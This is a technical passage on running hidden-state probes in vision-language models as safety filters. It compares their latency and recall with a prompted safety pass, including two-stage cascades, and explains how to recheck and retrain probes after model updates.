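The encoder's states are available first, followed by the projector's output. In the decoder, an ordinary prefill takes all positions through one layer before starting the next, so the states of the image tokens at layer 18 are ready no earlier than that of the final prompt token. States at generated tokens come after the prefill, one token at a time.

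For the document rule, the company can run the encoder as soon as the upload finishes and reject a passport before the user types anything. It can apply the hazard rule only once it has the complete request.

A probe halfway up the decoder could in principle stop a bad request and save half of the decoder's prefill for that request. But if 1% of requests break the rule, this saves at most 0.5% of the total, so the company should choose the depth by accuracy rather than speed.

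Zhang and colleagues compared the running time of a probe on saved states with that of a safety pass, in which the same model runs again with instructions to judge the request. They used an NVIDIA H20, a data-center graphics card. A faster version of the safety pass reuses the intermediate results the model has already stored for the image and the request. The table gives milliseconds per request.

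| Method | Qwen3-VL-8B, one request at a time | Batches of 32 | SmolVLM2-2.2B, one request at a time | Batches of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.234 | 0.100 | 0.226 | 0.105 |
| Safety pass with stored results | 45.27 | 9.90 | 31.84 | 4.76 |
| Separate safety pass | 95.82 | 112.31 | 223.41 | 150.84 |

In a separate run with complete requests, the probe added 0.36% to Qwen3-VL's 68.0 ms prefill. The probe saves time but no memory, since peak use was about 16.5 GiB with either method. These measurements come from one machine without the scheduling of a busy server, so the ratios will differ elsewhere.

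Kogilathota and colleagues report a larger figure, 10 to 15 ms for their neural network probe on an RTX 4090, a consumer card. That is under 1% of the time for a full answer of 100 tokens, but if the probe has to finish before the first token, it delays that token by the full 10 to 15 ms. A network of this size has roughly 2 million weights, and the arithmetic should take well under a millisecond, so most of the delay is probably software overhead that a developer could remove. Verma and colleagues give a less specific figure, stating that their detector is about 120 times faster than the next fastest method they compared.

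Whether the slower check is worth the extra time depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues trained a second probe on the states from the safety pass. They compared it with the ordinary probe on unseen images, with a target of 5% false alarms for both.

| Model and benchmark | Recall, ordinary probe | Recall, probe on the safety pass |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VSCBench | 41.3% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MSSBench | 29.9% | 55.8% |
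| SmolVLM2-2.2B, VSCBench | 34.9% | 10.1% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B, MSSBench | 40.3% | 26.0% |

The larger model does better when instructed to judge safety, and the smaller one does worse. The ordinary probe here reads the average image token, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better for a joint label like the hazard rule.

An operator can also combine the two and run the safety pass only on requests that the faster probe flags. On Qwen3-VL and VSCBench, this took 22.6 ms per request on average, because about 23% of requests reached the second stage. If the probe flagged 5% of traffic, the average would be about 5 ms. But a request has to exceed two thresholds to be flagged, which lowers recall. On SmolVLM2, false alarms fell to zero, while recall dropped from 34.9% to 4.2% on VSCBench and from 40.3% to 16.9% on MSSBench. The reverse arrangement, which sends every unflagged request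 to the safety pass, saved little time because more than 90% of requests still went through both stages.

### After the model changes

A probe's weights are specific to one version of one model. CARD provides separate probes even for the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL, and each comes with its selected layer and fitted scaling. The company should record these too, along with the token position, chat template, system prompt and image resolution, because changing any of them can shift the scores.

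It doesn't have to start over after every update. If it keeps a few hundred labeled requests with their old scores, one new run shows how much work is left:

1. If the scores are unchanged, the probe and threshold can stay.
2. If the scores have shifted but still rank the requests correctly, the company needs a new threshold.
3. If the ranking has deteriorated, it should retrain the probe at the same site.
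4. If retraining doesn't restore the old accuracy, it has to repeat the search over depths, with a new test set.

The two rules also lead to different maintenance work. When an update changes only the decoder's weights, the document probe needs no retraining because its inputs from the vision encoder stay the same. The hazard probe reads the decoder, so the company has to check it after every such update.
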